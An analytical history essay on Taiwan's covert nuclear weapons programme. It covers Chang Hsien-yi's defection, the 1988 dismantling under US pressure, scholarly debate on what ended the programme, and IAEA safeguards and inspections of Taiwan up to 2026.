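Chang was an army colonel who had helped build the programme he later exposed. He told Cheung that the students Taiwan sent to the United States all knew they were there to learn skills for making weapons, although nobody had put this in writing. He trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering. After returning to Taiwan in 1977, he led INER's work on simulating nuclear explosions.

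By Chang's account, the CIA first approached him in 1969 or 1970, when a man who claimed to work for a company in the nuclear power business phoned and offered him lunch. Chang declined, and learned only years later who the caller was. When CIA officers approached him again during a trip to the United States in 1980, he agreed to talk. He passed a lie-detector test, did occasional tasks, and became a regular informant in 1984. Lo and Chung report instead that the CIA first contacted him in 1982. The discrepancy hardly matters, but the chronology does depend on Chang's memory of events decades earlier.

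A case officer whom Chang knew as "Mark" met him every two or three months in Taipei, often near the Shilin night market, and wrote down his answers. They mostly discussed what the government was buying for weapons research and what officials had said in meetings. Chang also photographed documents and confirmed information that the CIA already had, so he cannot have been its only source.

Chang's reports were valuable because they were hard to deny. Albright told Cheung that Chang gave Washington strong enough evidence to confront Taiwan directly. Albright knows the case well, but he has relied on Chang for his own research. The CIA's reports from Taipei remain secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much Chang added to what the Americans would have learned anyway.

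Chang has given several reasons for helping them. He took seriously a warning by Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, that Beijing would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 strengthened his view that the programme had to stop. He also told Focus Taiwan in 2017 that he had feared ambitious politicians might use the weapons. According to Albright and Stricker, the Reagan administration had a similar fear that Hau might seize power when the ailing president, Chiang Ching-kuo, died, and then order the building of bombs. Hau did neither, and Chiang's successor later made him premier.

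The CIA took Chang out of Taiwan in January 1988, before the United States confronted the Taiwanese government. According to The Diplomat, American officials thought his information was so specific that Taiwanese investigators would identify him as the source, and a trial would have embarrassed both sides. By Chang's account, a company registered in the United States got him a work visa, and he flew on a new passport from Kaohsiung to Seattle via Hong Kong. His wife travelled through Japan.

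Taiwan issued a warrant for Chang's arrest. It expired in 2000, but he has never gone back. Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Cheung that Chang was a traitor, because the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. Lo Chih-cheng, a legislator from the Democratic Progressive Party, said that Chang had escaped Taiwan's courts but would have to answer to history. Chang says he acted for the people of Taiwan and betrayed nobody. Albright and Stricker want the government to recognise him as a hero.

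The charge of treason against Chang is strong if it concerns only what he did. He was a serving officer who gave military secrets to a foreign intelligence service, which would be a crime almost anywhere. In his defence, Taiwan was an authoritarian state with no public debate about the programme that he could have joined. The physicist Wu Ta-you had tried to slow the work in the late 1960s, as an adviser to Chiang Kai-shek, and failed.

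Huang's argument is about the outcome and is weaker. Taiwan could not have bargained with a secret bomb, and announcing one would have tested Deng's threat. Albright and Stricker found no sign of a developed strategy for using the weapons, beyond a belief that announcing them would deter China. Albright also thinks the United States might have cut its military support. Su Tzu-yun, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, points out that precision missiles can now destroy a landing force, the use the government once had in mind for small nuclear weapons.

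### From the visit to INER to the last fuel shipments

Ordinary nuclear diplomacy went on almost until the day of the confrontation. The US National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists State Department papers from this period that went through a declassification appeal. Their titles mention a November 1987 meeting at Brookhaven on improving the TRR and, on 22 December, assistance with converting it. A draft agreement on the second phase of fuel shipments is dated 7 January 1988. The diplomats may not have known what the CIA knew, or they may have kept talking to avoid alerting Taiwan.

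Chiang died that month, and Lee Teng-hui became president on 13 January, according to the notes that accompany Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1988). The Americans already had a plan by then. Albright and Stricker date the American decision to act to 1987, and Chang had probably left before Chiang died. Cheung writes that Washington used the change of president to press Lee, a reformer. Lee may have been easier for the Americans to deal with than Chiang.

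Soon after Chang's disappearance, American officials visited INER and found the hot cells. They demanded that Taiwan dismantle them and shut down the TRR. Burr writes that the Reagan administration also insisted that Lee sign a memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research. Thinking Taiwan describes written guarantees from Lee to Reagan, along with promises to ship the remaining heavy water to the United States and to close the reactor while engineers converted it to use ordinary water. The two governments had been discussing conversion, a gentler word than closure, for ten years, but the TRR never ran again.

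When Burr described these events in 2007, requests to declassify the American records were still pending, so he relied on a magazine article, a news report and a book. The order in which the visit, the demands and Lee's promise came is therefore less well documented than the shipments that followed.

The reactor had stopped by late March. A State Department paper of 21 March covers IAEA safeguards and the decommissioning of the TRR. Three days later the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) summarised a *New York Times* report that Taiwan had shut the reactor and stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium. The report named Chang as the informant. Taiwan had repeatedly denied any plan to make nuclear weapons.

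American specialists oversaw the dismantling of the separation plant, and then Taiwan filled it with concrete. Albright and Stricker write that this took 50 trucks and most of the island's concrete production for a day. The second claim is hard to believe, because a concrete truck carries less than ten cubic metres. Fifty loads would come to a few hundred cubic metres, a small amount for an island of 20 million people during a building boom. The trucks may have made many trips, or the account may be exaggerated. Either way, the concrete made the plant much harder to reopen than a lock or a seal would have.

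The heavy water was shipped to the United States next. State Department papers on the transfer date from 20 May to 20 June 1988. Without that heavy water, a later government could not restart the TRR unless it imported more or made its own. According to The Diplomat, Taiwan had once hidden equipment for making heavy water.

Used fuel took longest to remove, although Taiwan had agreed in June 1982 to send all of it to the United States. Negroponte put the probable cost of the whole project at about $100 million. The 1982 agreement settled who would pay for the rods of Canadian origin, which accounted for about $20 million, but left the other costs unsettled. Taiwan had agreed to discuss part of those once shipments had begun. The reactor kept running, and between June 1982 and March 1986 it discharged about 675 more rods, enough for four significant quantities of plutonium at 50 grams a rod.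 In October 1987 the State Department was writing about delays in the schedule.

Shutting the reactor ended the supply of new rods, so from then on each shipment reduced the stock. Cheung gives the impression that the fuel left within months of Chang's departure. Albright and Stricker write that removing "the vast bulk" of it took a few years, which is more likely for a project of this size. "The vast bulk" also means that some fuel remained.

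American attention extended beyond INER to the Chungshan Institute, whose director had not wanted American visitors ten years earlier. Two State Department papers from October 1988 concern a visit there. Albright and Stricker write that American dealings with Taiwan also led to a rule that kept nuclear research out of military programmes and secret military research out of nuclear ones. By the end of 1988, according to The Diplomat, the United States no longer had significant concerns about Taiwan's nuclear work.

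### What the IAEA knew and reported

The IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1988* (1989) contains no hint of any of this. The secretariat stated, as in earlier years, that it had detected no diversion of a significant amount of safeguarded material and no misuse of safeguarded facilities for weapons. The safeguards chapter mentions Taiwan only in notes, one of which is attached to a sentence about the eleven states where the Agency was applying item-specific safeguards.

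The statement may have been correct. Nobody has shown that fuel was missing from the TRR, and the unfinished plant was probably not on the inventory. The report does say that some of the eleven states had nuclear plants, running or under construction, that inspectors could not visit. But the Agency did not count Taiwan as one of the eleven, so even this general warning did not cover it.

No published evidence shows that inspectors knew about the separation plant before the Americans confronted Taiwan. Albright and Stricker credit the Agency with important discoveries several times during the programme, but say it also missed things under a weak agreement. The State Department wrote papers on IAEA safeguards in Taiwan in March, June and July 1988, so American officials were clearly thinking about the Agency's role in the closure. It is unclear whether they told the Agency everything they had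 found.

No published decision of the IAEA's Board finds Taiwan in breach of its safeguards agreements. The Board would have had trouble building a case on an empty plant that Taiwan perhaps had no duty to declare. The United States did not want a case either. According to The Diplomat, it never challenged Taiwan's programme in multilateral forums, and the State Department wanted to spare Taiwan public embarrassment and a private confession. A formal complaint would also have put Taiwan's nuclear work before a Board on which Beijing by then had a seat. Beijing probably knew something already, since Albright and Stricker report that American and Chinese officials shared limited information about Taiwan's nuclear activities at meetings called "Opera Organizations".

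Keeping the matter quiet got the reactor closed, but it left the Agency without a full account of the past. The American Institute in Taiwan's *2004 AIT-TECRO JSCCNC* (2004) records a meeting between officials from both sides in Seattle in November 2004. David Yao, of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, told the Americans that IAEA samples suggested possible nuclear activities in the 1980s and that INER could not explain them satisfactorily. Some of the people who knew what had happened had died. Alex Burkart of the State Department offered to share some of his records from the past 30 years. The samples are a reason for caution about the claim that INER never separated plutonium, though they do not prove that it did.

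As far as the published record shows, no American or IAEA inspector found the separation plant without help from an inside source. The United States had claimed unlimited access since 1977, and its teams had visited repeatedly. But a right to enter any building is of little use to a team that does not know which building to ask for, or that accepts a plausible explanation there. The Americans knew what to look for from Chang's information, which the visit to INER then confirmed.

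Inspection had some value even without him. Inspectors and visiting teams had made important finds in the 1970s, such as the hidden exit from the TRR's fuel pond. Regular fuel checks also made it hard for Taiwan to use its plutonium unnoticed. But under Hau's plan, the fuel could stay where it was until the order came. If the plant had been ready by then, the inspectors' first sign would have been missing rods, perhaps three to six months before Taiwan had a bomb.

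## Judging how much American pressure achieved

Taiwan gave way to American demands in 1976, 1977, 1978 and 1988. One can count all four as successes for American pressure, or count the first three as failures because suspect work continued or resumed after each. Scholars disagree along similar lines, and also about which American threats Taiwan's leaders feared.

### What Washington could withhold

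American officials talked most about nuclear trade. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) recounts that as early as 1957, a US National Security Council report argued that American dominance in civilian nuclear technology would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards. Documents published by Burr show that the American ambassador used this dominance in January 1973, when he warned Taiwan's foreign minister that a "marginal small local reprocessing plant" could endanger the island's nuclear power industry and its wider economy.

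Taiwan still had no working nuclear power station when it gave way to American pressure in September 1976 and April 1977. The pressure threatened reactors that it was still building and had largely committed to paying for. In May 1977, a few weeks after Taiwan accepted the American terms, Victor Cheng of its Atomic Energy Council was in Washington to discuss the licence for the first of these reactors. Ambassador Unger urged the State Department to give Cheng "every consideration" because he wanted to strengthen the moderates among Taiwan's nuclear officials.

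By 1985 Taiwan's six American-built power reactors generated about half of its electricity. A fuel cut-off would therefore have done far more damage in 1988 than in 1976. The damage would still have taken time to appear, because a freshly loaded reactor can run for a year or more before it needs new fuel.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which allowed exports to be suspended, turned this dependence into what Burr calls "a club". The Act also required tougher terms in cooperation agreements, and Taiwan was approaching the limit on how much fuel the United States could supply under its existing agreement, so the two governments began to renegotiate it. The Americans wanted a confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the NPT and by the secret understandings of 1976 to 1978. The two governments may not have settled this until 1980, and the old agreement stayed in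 force until 2014 anyway. The Act strengthened the American position from 1978 on, but it can't explain why Taiwan gave way in the two earlier rounds.

INER also needed American licences. In 1980 it asked for heavy water and a type of research fuel. American officials in Taipei particularly wanted to approve the fuel, because it would encourage INER to work on problems that mattered to the Taiwan Power Company. According to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), Washington forced Taiwan to close the Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR) in 1988 by threatening to stop shipments of heavy water.

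It is harder to document that the United States used arms sales to apply pressure. Burr argues that Chiang Ching-kuo gave his firmest assurance, in September 1978, partly because he knew that Taiwan would still depend on American weapons after Washington recognised Beijing. Burr is inferring Chiang's reasoning, since no released document shows an American official telling him that arms sales were at stake. The Institute for Science and International Security credits the United States with preventing Taiwan from building ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon to China, but says that American military cooperation inadvertently helped Taiwan develop the fighter that was meant to carry one instead.

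The possibility that the United States would leave Taiwan to face China alone added weight to all of this pressure. Kogan (2013), in *Proliferation Among Friends*, writes that Washington repeatedly threatened to abandon the island. In the papers Burr published, Washington mostly threatened only to end nuclear cooperation, perhaps because the larger threat did not need to be stated.

### Sanctions, abandonment or inspection

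Political scientist Nicholas Miller gives most of the credit to sanctions. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions work better than their record suggests. A government that depends on the United States and expects sanctions won't start a weapons programme, so nobody sees the sanctions working. The governments that go ahead anyway are mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions against them fail.

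Taiwan does not quite fit this pattern, because it started its programme in the 1960s, before Washington had shown that it would punish anyone. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller argues that a credible threat can also stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. His evidence for Taiwan includes the timing of the Symington Amendment, an American law that cut off economic and military aid to countries trading in enrichment technology without proper safeguards. Congress passed it in June 1976, but it took effect only in August 1977. In Miller's account, Taiwanese officials did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the new rules, and they stopped the programme once they understood the penalties.

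Lanoszka objects that American inspectors found signs of secret enrichment work within a year of the amendment taking effect, and that Chang Hsien-yi exposed another reprocessing project a decade later. He concludes that the United States had "uneven success", which it owed more to intelligence than to sanctions.

His first example, the laser research, is the weaker one, because Vance himself had accepted that it was not clear defiance. The separation plant of the 1980s is a much bigger problem for Miller. By 1985 Taiwan's leaders had been through three confrontations and could hardly have underestimated American determination, but the military still ordered INER to prepare to build weapons.

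Lanoszka probably draws too sharp a contrast between intelligence and sanctions. The Americans learned from Chang what to demand, but his information gave Taiwan no reason to comply. Pakistan built a bomb even though Washington knew a good deal about its programme in the 1980s.

Gene Gerzhoy found in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that American protection was not enough to end West Germany's interest in the bomb between 1954 and 1969. Washington also had to threaten to withdraw that protection. Miller (2016), reviewing the article in *Article Review 50*, explains that in Gerzhoy's theory the threat has to come with an assurance that the ally will keep its protection if it gives up the programme. Whether this works depends on how much the ally relies on its protector militarily. Gerzhoy counts 12 American clients, out of 27, that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold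 War. Miller includes Taiwan among those that did so even while hosting American troops and nuclear weapons.

Taiwan fits half of this theory. It depended heavily on the United States and gave in to American pressure, but Washington could not offer a convincing assurance because it was preparing to end the defence treaty whatever Taiwan did.

Kogan distinguishes punishing an ally from taking away its means of making a weapon, which he calls coercion by denial. He argues that threats to Taiwan's security and its power programme did not change its leaders' minds. In his account, intrusive inspections and dismantling stopped the work regardless of what the leaders wanted, and Washington offered little in return. In a companion paper, *Coercing Allies* (Kogan, 2013), he finds that denial works better on highly dependent allies than on more independent ones.

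This fits the events of 1988 well. Denying Taiwan the equipment had the lasting effect, but American teams could inspect INER and dismantle its equipment only because Taiwan let them in, fearing the consequences of refusing.

David Albright and Andrea Stricker, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, attribute the outcome to pressure that Taiwan "could not resist". According to the institute's summary of their book, Taiwan had to choose between relying on the United States and acting alone, which would have meant losing reactor fuel, imports for its civilian and defence industries, and its closest ally. They stress that Taiwan disarmed without resolving its conflict with China or fully trusting the Americans to protect it. They also warn that few countries are exposed to such extreme pressure.

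### Why a weaker guarantee pushed Taiwan both ways

Each step Washington took towards Beijing in the 1970s gave Taiwan's leaders another reason to want a bomb. Unger wrote to Washington in early 1977 that Taiwan's behaviour would probably depend on how secure it felt. That June the embassy warned against complacency, because "underlying security fears" would continue to give some officials an argument for nuclear weapons.

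Lanoszka asks how threatening to abandon an ally can stop it from seeking nuclear weapons. If allies seek them because they doubt their protector, the threat should make them work faster.

Timing is part of the answer. Taiwan would have needed years of work before a bomb could protect it, but would have started losing American fuel and weapons at once. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, describes the years in between as a period of vulnerability, when both enemies and allies try to stop the programme. He thinks this vulnerability would ease only once a country had an arsenal large enough to survive an attack, perhaps 100 weapons or more. Taiwan could not have built that many quickly, and China had threatened to attack if it tried.

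As the American commitment shrank, what remained also became more valuable to Taiwan. After 1979 Taiwan had no treaty and few diplomatic partners, so it could not easily replace American arms or the chance that American forces would help it. Lanoszka suggests instead that Taiwan persisted because it had already lost its treaty and had little left to lose. This would explain why the military tried again in the 1980s, but not why the government gave in so quickly when the Americans found out.

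A government under both pressures would want to obey while keeping its options open. General Hau's 1985 order fits this, since it stopped short of finished weapons, which would have brought the punishment Taiwan feared.

### South Korea, Pakistan and India

South Korea was in a similar position. Lanoszka traces its weapons programme to Nixon's unexpected announcement that he would withdraw an American army division. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States pressed Seoul to stop and got it to ratify the NPT. South Korea was vulnerable to this pressure because it needed American money and technology, and its programme had not got far. As in Taiwan, problems continued after the first settlement. Carter's plan to withdraw the remaining ground troops revived the concern in 1977, and violations of safeguards continued into the early 1980s. Lanoszka rates the evidence that the alliance made South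 Korea stop as inconclusive.

The two cases suggest that an ally that depends on the United States will stop the nuclear work Washington has found, but is then tempted to start again if it doubts American protection. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that one solution would be to give his country the same nuclear protection as Japan. South Korea already had that protection, along with American nuclear weapons on its soil. An assurance is of little use if the people it is meant to restrain don't know or don't believe they have it.

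Pakistan shows how American pressure can weaken when the United States comes to need the other country more. In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) argue, against the common view that Washington did little, that it tried to stop the Pakistani programme, failed, and then tried to prevent further steps such as testing. Tzeng found in declassified files that the United States had enough influence in the 1970s to interfere with Pakistan's purchases abroad. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets and, according to Dalton, chose to overlook the weapons work. Pakistani nuclear technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

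In *Defending Frenemies*, Taliaferro compares American policy towards Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and concludes that every administration from Kennedy to the first Bush cared most about containing Soviet influence. This helps explain why Washington was more lenient with Pakistan's nuclear programme than with Taiwan's, although both countries depended on the United States. Pressing Pakistan too hard would have weakened the campaign against the Soviets in Afghanistan, while a Taiwanese bomb would have damaged relations with Beijing, which Washington was cultivating partly as a counterweight to Moscow.

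India was not an American ally and did not rely on the United States for its defence. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Burr writes that Washington lacked the power to change the direction of India's or Pakistan's nuclear programme.

A civilian power programme did not by itself give the United States leverage over a country. Miller's 2017 article lists nine countries that had power reactors running or under construction when their weapons programmes ended, or while those programmes may still have been continuing. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa got the bomb, while Argentina, Brazil, Iran, South Korea and Taiwan did not. Of the eight countries that sought nuclear weapons without a power programme, three succeeded. Taiwan stood out because the United States supplied its reactors, fuel and arms, and was its only plausible defender.

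### Four rounds and no bomb

Each time, Taiwan gave up what the Americans had found and kept something it could use later.

| Year | What Taiwan gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Plans for a reprocessing plant | The hot laboratory and the TRR |
| 1977 | The hot laboratory and the heavy-water reactor project | The TRR, which restarted in 1978 |
| 1978 | Laser enrichment research | The TRR and a growing stock of used fuel |
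| 1988 | The TRR, its heavy water and the unfinished separation plant | Trained scientists and, for a time, used fuel |

The first three settlements relied heavily on promises and left the TRR in place. According to the institute's summary, the 1977 agreement forced only a temporary halt to the secret weapons work, and its ambiguities left Taiwan room to interpret it. The 1988 settlement lasted because it removed equipment that would have taken years to replace. This suggests that the United States could have succeeded eleven years earlier if it had refused to let the reactor restart.

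Burr called the results of the 1970s an "incomplete success", which seems fair for that decade. For the whole period, the strongest evidence of success is that Taiwan, which began its programme in 1967, still had no working plant to separate plutonium in quantity in January 1988. France, which faced much weaker American pressure, set up its first working groups on nuclear weapons at the end of 1954 and tested a bomb in February 1960. The comparison is rough because France was also richer and had more scientists, but wealth alone probably doesn't account for so large a difference.

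Accounts differ on whether Taiwan ever separated plutonium. Burr writes that it had not done so by 1988, whereas Lanoszka says that it experimented with separation in the early 1980s. Small experiments are possible, given the IAEA samples that INER could not explain, but no published account suggests that Taiwan separated anything close to a significant quantity.

Growing caution among suppliers, as well as American pressure, held Taiwan back. In a review of Miller's later book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Macdonald notes that the two effects are hard to separate because exporters tightened their controls in the same years that Congress introduced sanctions. The United States still deserves some of the credit for the suppliers' caution, since it had pressed West Germany to stop the sale of a reprocessing plant in 1973.

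Taiwan's leaders also restrained themselves. In 1967 the physicist Wu Ta-you apparently persuaded Chiang Kai-shek to drop a plan to buy a German reactor, arguing that the weapons project cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the United States. This took no American threat, and the State Department had even decided that it could not block the sale if the reactor came under IAEA safeguards.

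Secrecy made it easier for Taiwan to give way, because Chiang Ching-kuo could accept humiliating terms in 1977 without defending them to voters or a free press. A government that has announced a nuclear programme as a matter of national pride would find it much harder to accept such terms. Secrecy also made Taiwan's promises easier to break, because few people there knew what the government had agreed to. No opposition party or newspaper could ask whether INER was complying, so the United States had to rely on its own visits and informants.

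That had changed by July 1995, when China fired test missiles into the sea near the island. President Lee Teng-hui, who had agreed to close the TRR seven years earlier, publicly suggested that Taiwan should reconsider its policy on nuclear weapons. He later said Taiwan had the ability to develop them but would not.

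## Checking for hidden nuclear activity today

When Lee said that Taiwan could build nuclear weapons but would not, the IAEA had no good way to check the second claim, because its inspectors could not search for undeclared laboratories. Secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea had exposed the same weakness, and in 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol to address it.

### The letters of 1998

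A state normally signs an Additional Protocol to supplement its safeguards agreement, but Taiwan could not because the IAEA does not recognise it as a state. Instead, on 25 March 1998, Bruno Pellaud, the Agency's deputy director general for safeguards, wrote to the chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council to propose that Taiwan apply the protocol's "measures". The chairman accepted by letter on 26 June. According to the White House papers, Taiwan's nuclear power programme was the first to which the Agency applied these measures.

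A government can easily withdraw such a letter. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily until 6 February 2006, when it told the Agency by letter that it had stopped. Taiwan could perhaps have done the same until 2014, when its new cooperation agreement with the United States made the measures a condition of nuclear trade.

The protocol requires a government to declare much more than its nuclear material. Under the model text, the government must describe every building on a nuclear site, its research on the fuel cycle (even research that uses no nuclear material) and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can then make visits, called complementary access, on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Invisible specks of plutonium can stay on walls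 and equipment for decades, so a wipe may reveal work that ended long ago. The Agency could already take samples at declared sites, but the protocol lets it do so in many more places.

These powers would have made the separation plant that INER began in the 1980s harder to hide. The model text requires governments to declare the construction of hot cells, so Taiwan would have had to report the plant or lie about it. An inspector at the TRR could have asked to see the building at two hours' notice. Samples would have revealed nothing, because INER had not yet processed any fuel there, but the inspector would have seen the shielding and could have asked what it was for, though Taiwan would probably have had a plausible answer. The protocol would have helped even less with the computer simulations, explosives tests and aircraft, because none of these is part of the fuel cycle.

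### The plutonium traces reported in 2004

The Associated Press' *Taiwan did plutonium testing* (13 October 2004) quoted unnamed diplomats as saying that the new IAEA samples pointed to plutonium separation until about 20 years earlier. If they were right, INER kept separating plutonium into the mid-1980s, although Taiwan had promised in 1976 to stop all work on reprocessing.

Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council called the report misleading. Its vice chairman, Yang Chao-yie, described the work as fuel research and told the Taipei Times that it had ended in the late 1970s. He said that only two gloveboxes (sealed cabinets for handling dangerous material) remained and that Taiwan would soon destroy them.

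Arms Control Today's *IAEA Investigating Egypt and Taiwan* quotes an American official who also thought the experiments might date from the 1970s. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said that Taiwan had worked on plutonium under IAEA safeguards sometime in that decade. The dispute was therefore largely about the period between about 1977 and 1984.

Experts close to the IAEA doubted that anyone could date the traces, according to TerraDaily's *Taiwan Will Never Develop Nuclear Weapons*. Chemists can date a clean sample from plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Purifying the plutonium removes the americium and restarts the clock, so the ratio between the two shows how long ago that happened:

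americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(years since purification ÷ 14.3) − 1

In 2004 the ratio would have been about 1.6 for plutonium purified in 1984 and 2.7 for plutonium purified in 1977. These are easy to tell apart in a clean sample, but dust from a laboratory that has handled several batches gives a mixture of dates. INER had also separated americium from plutonium in the 1970s, and any americium left behind would make later work look older.

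By November INER still could not explain the samples. The American Institute in Taiwan reported that the Atomic Energy Council was also questioning the military's Chungshan Institute and would meet it again in December. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in November that more old cases would probably surface. He planned to put most of them in the annual safeguards report and bring to the Board only those that involved concealment or a proliferation concern. No published record shows the Board taking up Taiwan's case.

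### The broader conclusion

The IAEA reports its conclusions about hidden nuclear activity in its yearly Safeguards Statement. For many states, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For others, it draws the "broader conclusion", which also covers undeclared material.

To draw the broader conclusion for a given year, the Agency's staff first check the declared material in the usual way. They then compare everything they know about the nuclear programme, including the government's declarations, findings from their own visits and outside information, and look for inconsistencies. They must also carry out complementary access where necessary and resolve every anomaly. They can draw the conclusion if they find nothing that raises a proliferation concern.

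The IAEA's safeguards statements show Taiwan's progress only in footnotes. The *Safeguards Statement for 2005* attaches the note "And Taiwan, China" to a group of 46 states for which the Agency was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity. The *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007) attaches the same note to the 32 states that received the broader conclusion. Another note groups Taiwan with Austria, Chile and six other states that received it for the first time.

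For this group, the Agency had found "no indication" that anyone had diverted declared material to other uses, or that a government was hiding material or nuclear work it should have declared. It therefore concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

The Agency's rules required it to resolve the question of the plutonium traces first, so its staff must have accepted some explanation between late 2004 and June 2007. Because they have not published it, historians still don't know whether INER separated plutonium in the 1980s.

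Taiwan's place in this group is legally odd. The Agency reserves the broader conclusion for states with both a full-scope safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and Taiwan has signed neither. India, whose safeguards agreement has the same item-specific form as Taiwan's, later brought an Additional Protocol into force. Yet the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016) limits its conclusion for India to listed items, while still including Taiwan in a footnote to the states with the broader conclusion. This is probably because Taiwan, unlike India, has accepted safeguards on everything nuclear on the island.

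The Agency decides each year whether to draw the conclusion again. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 75 of the 137 states with both kinds of agreement received it for 2024. The European Union noted that Ukraine again did not receive it for 2025. There is no public sign that Taiwan has lost it.

"No indication" is weaker than proof that nothing is hidden. The Agency also reported nothing wrong for 1988, but that report covered only safeguarded items. An undeclared plant today would make the broader conclusion false, so the Agency's staff have a reason to look for one.

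### A year of inspections

Once the Agency has drawn the broader conclusion, it can inspect declared sites less intensively, because diverted fuel is less worrying if there is no hidden plant to reprocess it. Taiwanese officials had hoped for this change in 2004.

The Nuclear Safety Commission, which replaced the Atomic Energy Council, lists each visit between July 2024 and June 2025. Grouped by purpose, the 108 person-days divide as follows:

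| Purpose of the visit | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Watching and checking the dry storage of used fuel | 39 |
| Installing and servicing equipment, and surveying a site | 27 |
| Checking stocks of nuclear material | 25 |
| Unannounced inspections | 6 |
| Complementary access | 6 |
| Checking the design of facilities | 5 |

Each of the six unannounced inspections took one person-day. Three were at the Kuosheng power station, two at Chinshan and one at Maanshan. The operator does not know when an inspector will arrive, so it cannot count on moving fuel unnoticed between scheduled visits.

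Inspectors used complementary access three times, twice at INER (now the National Atomic Research Institute) and once at National Tsing Hua University, which has a small research reactor. They also took environmental samples at the university in March 2025. The Agency made only 64 complementary access visits worldwide in 2015, so three a year is not unusually low.

According to the White House papers, by 2014 INER had given up all its fuel-cycle work except a laboratory for examining used reactor fuel. INER deserves the attention because this work, though legitimate and needed by a power company, requires some of the same shielded equipment as small-scale reprocessing.

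The five sites on the Taiwanese list are a tiny part of the Agency's workload, which in 2024 included more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities worldwide (IAEA, 2025). Since 1995 Taiwan has kept a nuclear expert at its representative office in Austria to deal with the Agency. The Nuclear Safety Commission's web page *IAEA* says that their cooperation also includes "transparency visits", a term the Agency generally uses for access that a government grants voluntarily.

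### Closed reactors and the fuel they leave behind

Taiwan has had no working power reactor since May 2025, when the 40-year licence for Maanshan's second unit expired. The Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026), and made phasing it out government policy after returning to power in 2016. But days before the last reactor closed, the opposition-controlled legislature allowed operators to apply for 20-year licence extensions.

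A referendum in August 2025 on restarting Maanshan won a majority but too few votes to pass. The Taiwan Power Company applied to restart the plant anyway in March 2026. The regulator had finished reviewing the restart plan by late September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026), but the company still had to complete safety inspections and studies of ageing and earthquake risk.

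Voters then backed nuclear power in another referendum on 28 November 2026. Preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) show 7.4 million votes in favour and 4.6 million against, above the required 5 million in favour. The result does not repeal the phase-out laws or authorise a restart. Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister, has said that Maanshan could run again as early as 2028. But in Focus Taiwan's *Mothballed Taiwan nuclear power plant's safety check could take years* (2025), he did not guarantee that date and said the checks could take 18 months to six years.

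A restart would bring new fuel shipments onto the inventory and make Taiwan depend on American supply again. Without one, inspectors would still have plenty to do, because closing a reactor stops the production of plutonium but leaves the existing stock in the used fuel. The amount is large. Taiwan's six reactors generated 42 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2011. If a third of their heat became electricity and each tonne of fuel gave 40 gigawatt-days of heat, then:

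fuel used in 2011 = (42,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 24 × 3) ÷ 40 ≈ 130 tonnes

At 1% plutonium, a single year's used fuel contains about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, or more than 160 significant quantities. The IAEA applies the same threshold to plutonium from power reactors, although that plutonium contains more of the heavier isotopes. The used fuel also becomes easier to handle with age, because after the first few years much of its radiation comes from caesium-137, whose radioactivity halves about every 30 years.

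The main change for inspectors is the move from ponds to dry storage. They can see and count fuel assemblies in a pond, but not inside a closed cask. Reopening a cask would be slow and expensive, so they have to check the fuel before loading, watch the transfer and seal the cask. This explains why more than a third of the person-days in the table went to dry storage, all at Chinshan. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *2024 Annual Report* describes the loading of two casks there between October and December 2024 as the first such operation in Taiwan. The company plans more storage at all three power stations. In 2014 Taiwan did not expect to open a permanent repository before 2055.

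In September 2024 the regulator let the former INER export some older uranium hexafluoride, the compound that most enrichment plants process. The institute has since shipped a first batch.

### Is there any support for a weapon?

*The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, a paper published by the University of Nottingham, finds no plans in Taiwan to develop nuclear weapons and "no domestic political advocacy" for doing so. It contrasts Taiwan with South Korea, where public debate has become more open to the idea. Taiwan is instead building conventional missiles that can strike military bases in mainland China.

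The paper is less convincing when it says that closing the reactors leaves "virtually no potential" to divert material for a bomb. The used fuel still contains far more plutonium than the TRR ever made. The main obstacle to diversion is that Taiwan has no reprocessing plant, and restarting Maanshan would not change that.

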